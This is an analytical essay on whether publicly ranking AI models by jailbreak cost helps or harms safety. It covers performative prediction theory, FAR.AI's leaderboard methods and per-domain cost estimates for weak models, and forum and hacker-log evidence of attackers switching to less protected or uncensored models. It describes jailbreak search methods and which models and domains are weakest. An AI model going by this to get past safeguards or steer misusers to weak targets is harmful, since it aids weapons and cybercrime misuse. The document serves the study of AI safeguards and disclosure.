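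These results assume that the number of attempts stays at 1,000, that every success does the same amount of harm, and that attackers who switch to B do as well there as those who were already using it. The results also assume that these attackers switch at once and stay after the repair, which is plausible because B is still the weaker model. Publication would look worse if the scores attracted new attackers, and better if the attackers who switched were less skilled than the others. The 90% is invented, and replacing it would require data on real displacement.

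The most questionable assumption is that B's developer would never have repaired the model without the publicity. Suppose instead that it would have done so after six months anyway. Without publication, six months at 110 successful attacks a month makes 660. If publication shortens the wait to two months, there are two months at 182 and four at 47, which makes 552, or 108 fewer. If it shortens the wait only to four months, the total is 822, or 162 more. Publication therefore reduces the number of successful attacks only if it shortens the wait to less than 2.8 months, a cut of more than half.

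After the sixth month, B would have been repaired in either case, and publication starts to do a little harm. Attackers would succeed 47 times a month with most of them gathered at B, compared with 35 if they were split evenly. After nine months, those 12 extra successes a month would offset the 108 prevented earlier, unless attackers drifted back to A.

### Can a public forecast still come true?

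A safety score becomes a forecast when someone uses it to predict how many attacks will succeed next month. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public forecasts of the economy were bound to fail. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he thought any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. A forecaster could try to adjust for this reaction, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

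Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, showed that a forecast can come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. If x is the published forecast and R(x) is the resulting outcome, the forecast comes true when x = R(x). They proved that such a forecast exists as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, which means that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

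Simon's argument can be shown on a square, with the forecast running from 0 to 100% along the bottom and the outcome from 0 to 100% up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right side must touch this diagonal. A point where it does is a fixed point, like the one where perceived and actual risk agree in the model of financial markets by Danielsson and colleagues.

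An election shows how the correct public forecast can differ from what the forecaster privately believes. If a pollster announces that a candidate is almost certain to win, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a simple formula for this, in which a confident forecast pulls the real chance back towards 50%:

new chance = w × 50% + (1 − w) × original chance, where w = 4 × (forecast − 0.5)²

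Suppose the original chance is 90%. If the pollster publishes 90%, w is 0.64 and the chance drops to about 64%, so the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes 77.7%, w is about 0.31 and the chance becomes 77.7%, so the forecast is right.

The theorem does not guarantee that a forecaster can find the right number by trial and error. Roger Buck thought it meant that repeated corrections would eventually catch up with people's reactions, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. Suppose a developer adds monitoring whenever a tester forecasts a high attack success rate, so that the actual rate is 20% minus 1.5 times the forecast, and never below zero. A forecast of 8% comes true, since 20 − 12 = 8, but the tester has to know the developer's rule to find it. A tester who starts with 10% and publishes each month's result as the next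 forecast will see 5%, 12.5%, 1.25% and 18.1%, and after that the results will alternate between 0% and 20% forever.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster must know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never discover the correct one. If forecasters do not know how far people will believe them, he finds that the result depends on who is reacting. People he calls "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If the group has a significant share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, it can come true because people act on it, even if the forecaster could not have predicted the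 outcome privately.

A published forecast that most attacks will target model B could lead criminals to avoid B because they expect its developer to react soon, or to choose B because they expect other attackers to share jailbreaks that work. The first response would tend to make the forecast wrong, and the second would tend to make it come true.

Economists have also disagreed about how often a correct forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct forecast exists in principle. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a market under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. For AI safety scores, the 1954 theorem is best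 read as a reply to Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, and it gives testers no method for correcting their figures.

### When retraining settles down

Developers train a safeguard such as a filter on the attacks they have seen, attackers adapt, and the developers retrain it, over and over. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) works out when such a cycle stops changing the model. Its theory covers any predictive model whose use changes the data it later receives. A model is performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data would not change it.

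They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings. For a filter, ε would be large if attackers changed their methods a great deal after a small update. The other two symbols, β and γ, describe the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the data, which training is meant to minimise. Training adjusts the settings to lower the loss, and β limits how much that adjustment can change when the data or the settings change a little. γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss around its lowest point. If γ is large, settings even slightly away from the best ones fit clearly worse, so only a big change in the data can move the best settings far.

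When the model changes, the data shifts by at most ε times the size of that change. The shift changes the loss gradient by at most β times as much, and retraining then moves the model's settings by at most the gradient change divided by γ. Each round of retraining therefore moves the model at most εβ/γ times as far as the round before. If εβ/γ is below one, the moves shrink towards zero.

Suppose a developer sets a filter's strictness each month to match the average sophistication of last month's attacks, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If the loss is half the square of their difference, β and γ both equal 1, so the cycle settles if ε is below 1. Suppose the attacks have an average sophistication of 30 when there is no filter, and each point of strictness raises that average by 0.6. Starting from zero, the developer sets the strictness to 30, then 48, then 58.8, with later settings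 approaching 75. If each point of strictness raised the average by 1.1 instead, the settings would be 30, 63 and 99.3, and the next would be off the scale.

Weak reactions alone do not guarantee that retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues show that it can fail to converge if any one of their conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the loss is a straight line, so γ is zero, and the model alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

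The theory also assumes that the same model always receives the same data, no matter when a developer uses it. This is doubtful when the data comes from attackers, because they remember what they learn. If a developer went back to January's filter in June, attackers could use everything they had learned about it in the meantime. The condition is therefore more useful for showing what makes a cycle unstable than for predicting whether a particular developer's filters will settle.

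Even a stable result can be bad. In the example with two models, testers who repeated their work after publication would again find 2% and 20% and have no reason to revise either score, even though successful attacks had risen by 65%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a model produces never contradict it. They also distinguish between a predictor that does well by learning the current pattern and one that does well by steering people into a pattern that is easier to predict. A publisher who checks only whether its safety scores are still accurate would not notice that publishing them had steered attackers to the weaker model.

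### Attackers who all choose the cheapest target

Both the 1954 theorem and the condition on ε require people to react gradually, but attackers who always choose the cheapest target react abruptly. Suppose attackers plan 1,000 jailbreak attempts, and all of them know the published cost to jailbreak each of two equally useful models. If model A costs $1,000 and model B costs $1,010, all 1,000 attempts go to A. If a new estimate puts A at $1,020, they all go to B. When the costs are nearly equal, a one-cent change can move every attack, so no value of ε is large enough to describe the reaction.

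Publishing a forecast can make it wrong, as in a game where a thief wants to get into a building with two identical doors and one guard. A forecaster announces which door the thief will try, and both the thief and the guard hear the announcement. The guard stands at the announced door, so the thief goes to the other one. No definite forecast can be correct, however well the forecaster understands the thief.

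A published forecast that a thief is equally likely to try either of two doors can be correct. It gives a guard who can watch only one door no reason to prefer either, so the guard tosses a coin. The thief then has the same chance of getting in at each door and may as well toss a coin too. If the thief does, the forecast is right. The same reasoning applies to a security team that can watch only one of two models with the same weakness.

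On Simon's square, the line showing the thief's reaction stays at the top while the forecast chance of "left" is below 50% and drops straight to the bottom once it is above. The line breaks at 50%, exactly where it would have met the diagonal, so a forecast of 50% is correct only if the thief then chooses at random. If he always went left at 50%, every forecast would be wrong. Perdomo and colleagues use an almost identical case to show that a stable model may not exist, and in their version retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *Fixed points and free will*, an online essay, describes how a person could defeat even a forecaster who gives probabilities, by choosing one option for certain when the forecast is close to even and choosing at random when it is lopsided.

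According to Sakai, Morgenstern discussed a similar puzzle, the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in papers of 1928 and 1935. As Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* retells it, Holmes is on a train to Dover that stops at Canterbury, and Moriarty, following behind, has to guess where he will get off. Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later solved the puzzle with probabilities. With the values they gave to each outcome, Moriarty should go on to Dover 60% of the time and Holmes should get off at Canterbury 60% of the time. The odds are uneven because Holmes gains more by escaping abroad from Dover than by getting off safely at Canterbury.

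Some critics of the 1954 theorem thought that jumps like the thief's were normal. The cosmologist John Barrow wrote in a 1998 letter that the fixed-point theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions others who think that people rarely react continuously. The objection is strong for a single attacker, who has to choose A or B, but weaker for a crowd, because the share of 1,000 attempts that go to B can change in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. That share will change gradually if attackers differ in what they know, what they want and how easily they can switch, but it will jump if they are all alike.

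Evidence from other settings suggests that people usually differ enough that they don't cluster at a cutoff. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, studied people who change their data to pass an automated test, such as a credit check. If everyone knew the rule perfectly and did only what was worthwhile, many people would score exactly at the pass mark, leaving a gap just below it. Lenders in the United States commonly used a cutoff of 620 for their best loans, but American credit scores from 2003 show no such cluster at 620. School exam scores in New York did cluster at the pass mark for a time, because teachers who knew the pass mark and controlled the marking pushed students over it. The cluster disappeared after the authorities reformed the marking.

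Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore suggest a model in which each person responds to a slightly mistaken version of the rule. These mistakes smooth out the group's overall response, so stable points exist again. Casual misusers of AI probably resemble the borrowers, with a vague idea of the rule and little control over the result. A criminal business that tests several models every week is closer to the teachers. More precise public scores could make attackers' estimates more alike, and their responses more sudden as a result.

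Sudden movement can do little harm, however. The extra harm from displacement equals the number of attempts that move times the difference between the success rates. If B's success rate is only 0.1 percentage points higher than A's, moving all 1,000 attempts from A to B adds one success. When attackers switch over a trivial difference, it is very hard to forecast which model they will attack, but large differences cause the worst damage, and even poorly informed attackers can notice them.

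*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasts can be accurate even if reactions to them jump, but the forecaster has to choose at random between several forecasts. In the two-door game, the forecaster could announce a 49.9% or a 50.1% chance of "left", with equal probability. The thief goes left after the lower number and right after the higher one. Anyone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest percent will see a forecast of 50% every time and a thief who goes left half the time, so the record looks perfect but doesn't help a guard who rounds choose a door. Perdomo proves that forecasts can match outcomes in this way and still explain none of the variation in them. A safety forecast could likewise have an excellent record and be no help in deciding which model to protect.

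Testers can also make their forecasts conditional, for example by predicting one success rate for B if its developer repairs it and another if not. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that a forecast conditional on people's response no longer changes its own outcome through that response. But a forecaster who wants to be accurate may then be tempted to misreport the forecast for one option so that people choose the other, whose results are easier to predict. A tester with a reputation to protect would have some reason to do this.

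### Conditions for backfiring, doing nothing and helping

Most theory about how people react to a rule assumes that they know the rule fully. Podimata considers this assumption useful for studying the worst case but far from realistic, because people seldom have full information. The same caution applies to attackers, so the effect of publishing a score depends on what they already knew and on what they and the developers do next.

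- Publication backfires if many attackers can switch cheaply, the scores differ widely, and attackers could not easily have found the difference for themselves, unless a repair comes soon and lasts. It also backfires if it shows attackers a method that the safeguards do not stop, or if developers fit their models to the test and regulators trust the improved score.
- It does nothing if attackers do not read the score, already know what it would tell them or cannot change target, and developers would have acted in the same way without it.
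- It helps if it leads developers to fix the underlying weakness early enough to outweigh any displacement, or if attackers who see a strong score give up instead of moving elsewhere.

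## What happens when safeguards are ranked in public?

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison much like the one between models A and B in the last section, but of real products. Its AI Security Leaderboard ranks models by what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, came last at about $58, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did little better at about $278. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000. Both regulators and people who want dangerous help can read this list.

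### How FAR.AI tested the models

For the tests in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques because developers tend to patch attacks that circulate widely. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random to imitate an attacker with a tool but no judgement, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

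The team fixed all 1,500 attacks in advance. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the model responds, can do better against strong safeguards. Simulating one requires far more resources, and the team left that for a later version.

The attacks tried to get help with 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were requests for technical details with few innocent uses, made without stating a purpose, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, the models refused practically all of the openly harmful requests when the testers used no jailbreak. Without a jailbreak, refusal rates on those requests would therefore have barely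 distinguished the four models.

Running every attack on every goal would have taken 2.16 million attempts for four models, so the team used a filter with three stages. They first tried each attack on eight goals in each domain and kept it if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried it on 24 new goals and again required it to succeed on half. An attack could pass in one domain and fail in another. The team ran the remaining attacks on all 72 goals in the domain and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54. The first stage loses few good attacks, because one that works 75% of the time has only about a 3% chance of succeeding on fewer than four goals out of eight.

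Three automated graders judged each response. One checked whether the model had complied, another whether it had answered the attacker's actual question, and the third how much of a list of harmful details for the attacker's goal it had provided. An attempt counted as a success only if it satisfied all three. FAR.AI staff also labelled 600 responses by hand and reviewed every disagreement with the graders a second time, without seeing the earlier verdicts. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

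The missed successes matter because of the 75% threshold. If the graders missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology they missed a third (20 of 60), so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and would usually fall below the threshold.

The errors are probably not spread so evenly, since an effective jailbreak tends to produce detailed answers that are easy to recognise. The same tests also found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. But the graders were least sensitive in the domain where Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, so their good results there may be partly due to the grading. The comparison between the two companies is more reliable, because the graders missed similar shares for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%).

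### Two weak models and two strong ones

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

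Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in some domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But both kinds of attack tended to do best against the same models and in the same domains. Across the ten combinations of the two weak models and five domains, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A crude test therefore gives developers and attackers a fair idea of where a skilled attacker would do best.

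Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's public announcement, obscures this by stating that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report instead counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain, and it lists none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

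Gleave thinks the difference exists because developers started with biology and because the line between harmless and dangerous requests is clearer there. International treaties name chemical weapons agents, and the sensitive knowledge is how to manufacture them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industrial chemistry. If he is right, Google and SpaceXAI know how to build stronger safeguards but have not yet applied them as well outside biology.

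### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 is an average. FAR.AI divided what it had spent on running the random attacks against Grok 4.5 by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of about $3,700. For Gemini the total was about $5,000. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and would not have to run every candidate on every goal to find it. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost of finding the first one:

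cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

The imagined attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and drops any that succeed on fewer than four. The attacker then tests each of the others on 103 requests, including the first eight. That many are needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the worse one and a 20% risk of rejecting the better one.

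Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents and a fifth of candidates pass the short test. Testing a candidate then takes an average of 8 + 0.2 × 95, or 27, attempts and costs 54 cents. If one candidate in 100 passes both tests, the attacker can expect to spend $54 to find one that does.

The redundancy factor raises this estimate if the successful jailbreaks resemble each other. Timm and colleagues consider a model less exposed if ten successful jailbreaks are variations on one idea than if they exploit ten separate weaknesses. If the overlap halves the effective number of successes, the estimate doubles to $108. This adjustment reflects a judgement about how to count weaknesses more than the difficulty of finding a jailbreak, because someone drawing at random from the same pool would hit one of ten near-duplicates as easily as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks.

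The method gives these estimates for each domain:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

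Changing the method leaves the models in the same order but reorders the domains. By the simple average, cyber was Grok's weakest domain, at $24. In this table, it is the most expensive to attack of the four domains where random search found anything. A developer deciding what to fix first, or an attacker deciding what to try first, would therefore put cyber first using the simple average and last of those four using this table.

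The amounts also depend heavily on the attacker's assumed method. Outside biology, an attacker who skips the short test and runs every candidate 103 times would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. When Timm and colleagues varied the length and strictness of the short test, Grok's median cost across the domains ranged from $120 to $925. Grok remained the cheapest model to jailbreak at every setting, followed by Gemini.

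The $14,200 lower bound comes from a different calculation, because the formula would give an infinite cost for a model with no successes. If one attack in N works, the chance that n attacks drawn at random all fail is about e^(−n/N), which drops to 5% when n is three times N. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about three attacks in 1,000 work. An attacker would then have to try at least 330 candidates on average, and the lower bound is the estimated cost of that search.

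The bound thus depends on how long the testers searched as well as on how strong the safeguards are. If they had tried twice as many random attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled for the same models. It also covers only attacks from this pool, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be vulnerable to methods that FAR.AI left out. According to the interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards.

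FAR.AI cautions in the announcement that these figures reflect difficulty and "not a price anyone would pay on a market". They include what the developer charges for using the model but not the attacker's time, the accounts lost to bans or the work of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's. A company that doubled its prices would double its cost to jailbreak without improving its safeguards.

The testers also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. The interview mentions one study in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and newer work by Anthropic researchers in which the loss almost disappears in recent models. A $58 jailbreak might yield some incorrect instructions, but Timm and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such errors.

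### The case for naming the weak models

Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists whom one model turns away "could potentially shop around" for another that will help. The announcement also argues that such a person is unlikely to give up after one refusal, so everyone's safety depends largely on the weakest of the leading models that person can access. FAR.AI then publicly identified the weakest models.

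FAR.AI published its ranking mainly to put pressure on developers. Until then, according to the announcement, companies had described their safeguards in their own terms and usually compared a new model with their own previous one. Customers could learn that a model had improved, but not that a competitor's was far better. FAR.AI hopes that a public ranking will make companies compete on security. It argues that developers with weaker safeguards have no technical excuse, because every weakness it found involves a known class of attack for which defences exist.

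The ranking therefore came with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds can reliably get usable harmful help in the five domains. FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers, so that one layer can catch attacks that another misses.

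A model that fails the standard lacks protection that competitors already use, though passing does not prove that a model is secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI, use it to decide which models to test most closely, or refer to it in international agreements. A pass or fail result would be enough for most of these purposes and would reveal less than a price list, although with four models it would still have pointed to the same two models.

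FAR.AI could instead have reported its findings privately and waited. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that private reporting works badly. Companies have inconsistent procedures, require confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from speaking publicly, and decide for themselves how severe the findings are, with an incentive to play them down. Researchers may also break a company's usage rules just by looking for weaknesses. In the interview, Gleave describes taking similar universal jailbreaks to two developers. One gave the problem top priority, and the other replied that it was "not on our roadmap". A developer like the second may respond only to publicity.

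FAR.AI's public report leaves out operational details of the jailbreaks that worked and shortens its sample transcripts. The companies received an unredacted version before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

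### Does the ranking itself help attackers?

These redactions hide the attack method, but a reader still learns which two models are weak, in which domains, and roughly how much effort each takes to attack. In the example with models A and B, the published success rates caused all the harm without anyone revealing a jailbreak.

The ranking may save a well-equipped attacker very little. Suppose someone with a toolkit like FAR.AI's doesn't know which of the four models is weakest and spends equally on each. They will have spent $58 on Grok after spending $232 in total, so the ranking would save them $174. The weaker the worst model is, the less it costs to find without the ranking. The ranking would save more for an attacker who would otherwise start with Claude and keep trying.

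A public ranking may matter most to casual misusers, who could not reproduce FAR.AI's search but might try a trick copied from someone else on the lowest-ranked model. The case against publishing depends heavily on whether attackers really choose models this way.

The leaderboard also left out models whose weights anyone can download, which may be the weakest targets. Its first version covers only models that people use through the developer's own service. FAR.AI tests every leading downloadable model and, according to The Cognitive Revolution, has never needed more than a few hours to break one. It plans to add them to the leaderboard once it has worked out a fair standard.

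For its own research, FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to draft harmful goals and write the sample answers behind its grading lists. A competent attacker could presumably do the same. If so, naming Grok and Gemini only adds two options to those an attacker already has, except for tasks beyond the ability of the best downloadable models.

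Attackers can switch models, which weakens the case for publishing safeguard rankings. Gleave expects that if every American company adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to downloadable models, most of which come from China. Even if public pressure led Google and SpaceXAI to adopt those safeguards, attackers could still use downloadable models, though these may be less capable.

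### Did the weak models improve?

The best argument for the ranking would be evidence that Google and SpaceXAI repaired their models sooner because of it. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4 and SpaceXAI to Grok 4.7, but FAR.AI does not appear to have published a retest showing whether their safeguards have improved since July. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, since some jailbreaks are more serious than others, and that the company was constantly improving its safeguards.

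The July report contains one comparison over time, from before the ranking came out. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, and random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall. SpaceXAI may have hardened the model in biology alone. Since it made that progress without a public ranking, later progress would not by itself show that the ranking worked.

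Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. In November 2026, its estimates for two newer models on requests about chemical weapons were 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 44% for Google's model and 13% for OpenAI's. Google's model still trailed, but Gray Swan's method differs from FAR.AI's, so these figures cannot show whether the gap had narrowed since July.

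The evidence on Grok is mixed. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5 Labs, a security vendor, put Grok 4.7 third for security, behind two Claude models. But 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, which test models against researcher-validated exploits, listed Grok in September 2026 as the most jailbroken model family over the previous six months. That period began well before FAR.AI published anything, so the list may largely reflect older versions of Grok. Both rankings are consistent with Grok having improved after July, but neither is good evidence that it did.

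In the example with models A and B, publication reduced the number of successful attacks only if it cut the wait for a repair by more than half. More than four months after FAR.AI's launch, there is no public evidence of how long the repairs took or would have taken without the ranking. The ranking may have reduced successful attacks, but its supporters cannot yet show that it did.

### Rankings for other buyers

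This pressure works only on a company that loses something by ranking badly, and customers want different things. Many want a model that refuses dangerous requests without being difficult about ordinary ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index for them on 1 December. The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks. An attacker learns less from a single score like this than from FAR.AI's prices, because a model can get a mediocre score by either complying too often or refusing too often.

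Other users want as few refusals as possible. For them, the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face ranks models partly by how willing they are to answer questions that others decline. People ask for it to include models that someone has deliberately modified to remove refusals. Many of its readers probably have lawful reasons, such as writing violent fiction or avoiding lectures on sensitive subjects. But the leaderboard measures much the same behaviour as a safety test, and a refusal that would improve a model's standing with FAR.AI counts against it on the UGI Leaderboard.

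FAR.AI withholds the working jailbreaks from its leaderboard so that attackers cannot use them. The UGI Leaderboard keeps its questions secret so that developers cannot tune models to them, but this also makes the ranking more reliable for a reader who wants a compliant model for a bad purpose. That reader would still not learn whether the model could give competent help with a weapon, because a model can be willing to discuss forbidden subjects without having expertise in them.

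The two rankings also give model makers opposite incentives. A company near the bottom of FAR.AI's list can move up by strengthening its safeguards, which may also end the harm the list causes by sending attackers to its model. Someone who wants to move up the UGI Leaderboard has a reason to remove more refusals.

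## Do attackers choose the least protected model?

Some attackers choose the least protected model. People on criminal forums complain about refusals and recommend models that refuse less, and at least one hacker switched from a model that refused to one without safeguards. Others keep arguing with a capable model until it complies, or pay for privileged access to it. The evidence shows that attackers react to refusals they meet themselves or hear about from each other, but not that they read rankings like FAR.AI's.

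### What forum users say

The best evidence comes from cybercrime forums. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched an archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

Hughes and colleagues then chose 3,203 threads to study closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a computer model had found in the data. They used a language model to pick the remaining 2,603, about four fifths of the sample, because these seemed to be about coding with AI. They warn that this last group by itself would give a misleading picture of what forum members do. Their findings about jailbreaks therefore come from a careful reading of many conversations and don't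 measure how common each behaviour is.

Forum users had some early success in jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. After late 2024 they grew frustrated, because working methods were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many reported that DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than its American rivals. The conversation then moved to models that users can download and run offline, which is an example of displacement. A jailbreak for such a model keeps working, but users found that these models were slower, were much less capable and needed powerful hardware.

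Anyone can join the forums in this study, so it provides little evidence about closed groups, organised crime or states. It also ends in December 2025, several generations of models ago. People with a reliable jailbreak may keep quiet about it, although Hughes and colleagues argue that a real breakthrough would normally have led someone to sell tools or guides on the forums.

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covers some forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers worked with a security company, Flare Systems, whose software found 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. They read summaries of them all and kept 163 conversations from 21 forums. Legal AI products came up in 61 of the conversations: ChatGPT in 32, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Grok in 11 and Gemini in 6.

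Users in these conversations also praised DeepSeek's light restrictions, and one reported that Grok would readily describe a method of fraud. But counting how often each model is mentioned is a poor guide to what hackers use, because people also mention models to complain about them. Claude, for example, often came up as the model that was hard to jailbreak. Some posters may also have been undercover security analysts.

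ReliaQuest, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the threats it describes, published a more recent review that mentions models from 2026. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reports a continuing shift towards uncensored open-weight models, which are downloadable models whose safeguards someone has removed. Some forums have threads that collect and rank these models. Attackers therefore do use rankings, but they compile the ones in these threads themselves. Like the UGI Leaderboard, these rankings help people find a model that will comply.

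### What hackers' own logs show

People may not do what they recommend on a forum. Cisco Talos' August 2026 report, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, draws on records of what hackers typed. Many AI coding tools save a log of each session, and some hackers had left theirs exposed online by mistake. These hackers were using "mostly closed AI models", according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

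Most of the attackers had little reason to switch models, because they often got what they wanted just by claiming to have permission. Cisco Talos, part of a company that sells security products, found no sophisticated jailbreaks.

When models did resist, hackers reacted in different ways. A Spanish-speaking hacker was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The hacker spent a long time trying to persuade one model to help, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting AI agent copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users. Another hacker, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model supplied the basic tool before it began to object, and this hacker kept arguing with it rather than switching to another.

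The logs cannot show what share of hackers use closed models. They come from tools that mostly rely on cloud services, so they may miss anyone who runs a model offline. They also cover only people careless enough to expose their logs. They do show that some capable criminals were still using the protected models well into 2026.

Hughes and colleagues found safeguards effective and Cisco Talos found them weak, perhaps partly because the people they studied wanted different kinds of help. Many of the forum users were beginners who wanted a chatbot to discuss openly illegal things. The hackers in the logs mostly asked for help with programming and security testing, which look much the same when a professional does them. Hughes and colleagues also found that forum members who got real use out of AI were mostly doing ordinary coding, which required no jailbreak.

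### How many uncensored models are there?

An attacker who wants to leave the protected models has thousands of others to choose from. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies, which other users had made so that the models would run on ordinary computers. (10a Labs is one of the contractors that tested Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic.)

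These copies make the supply hard to remove. If Hugging Face deletes an original, an average of 2.4 compressed versions remain in other accounts and sometimes on other sites. One of the most active copiers, with 936 models, has disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of those models still circulate. Production of original uncensored models also rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a new tool automated the process in November 2025. By July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled uncensored, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

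10a Labs found 1,643 publicly shared applications that use or recommend uncensored models and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could also serve lawful purposes, so the number of uncensored models does not measure criminal demand. A language model classified the applications, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

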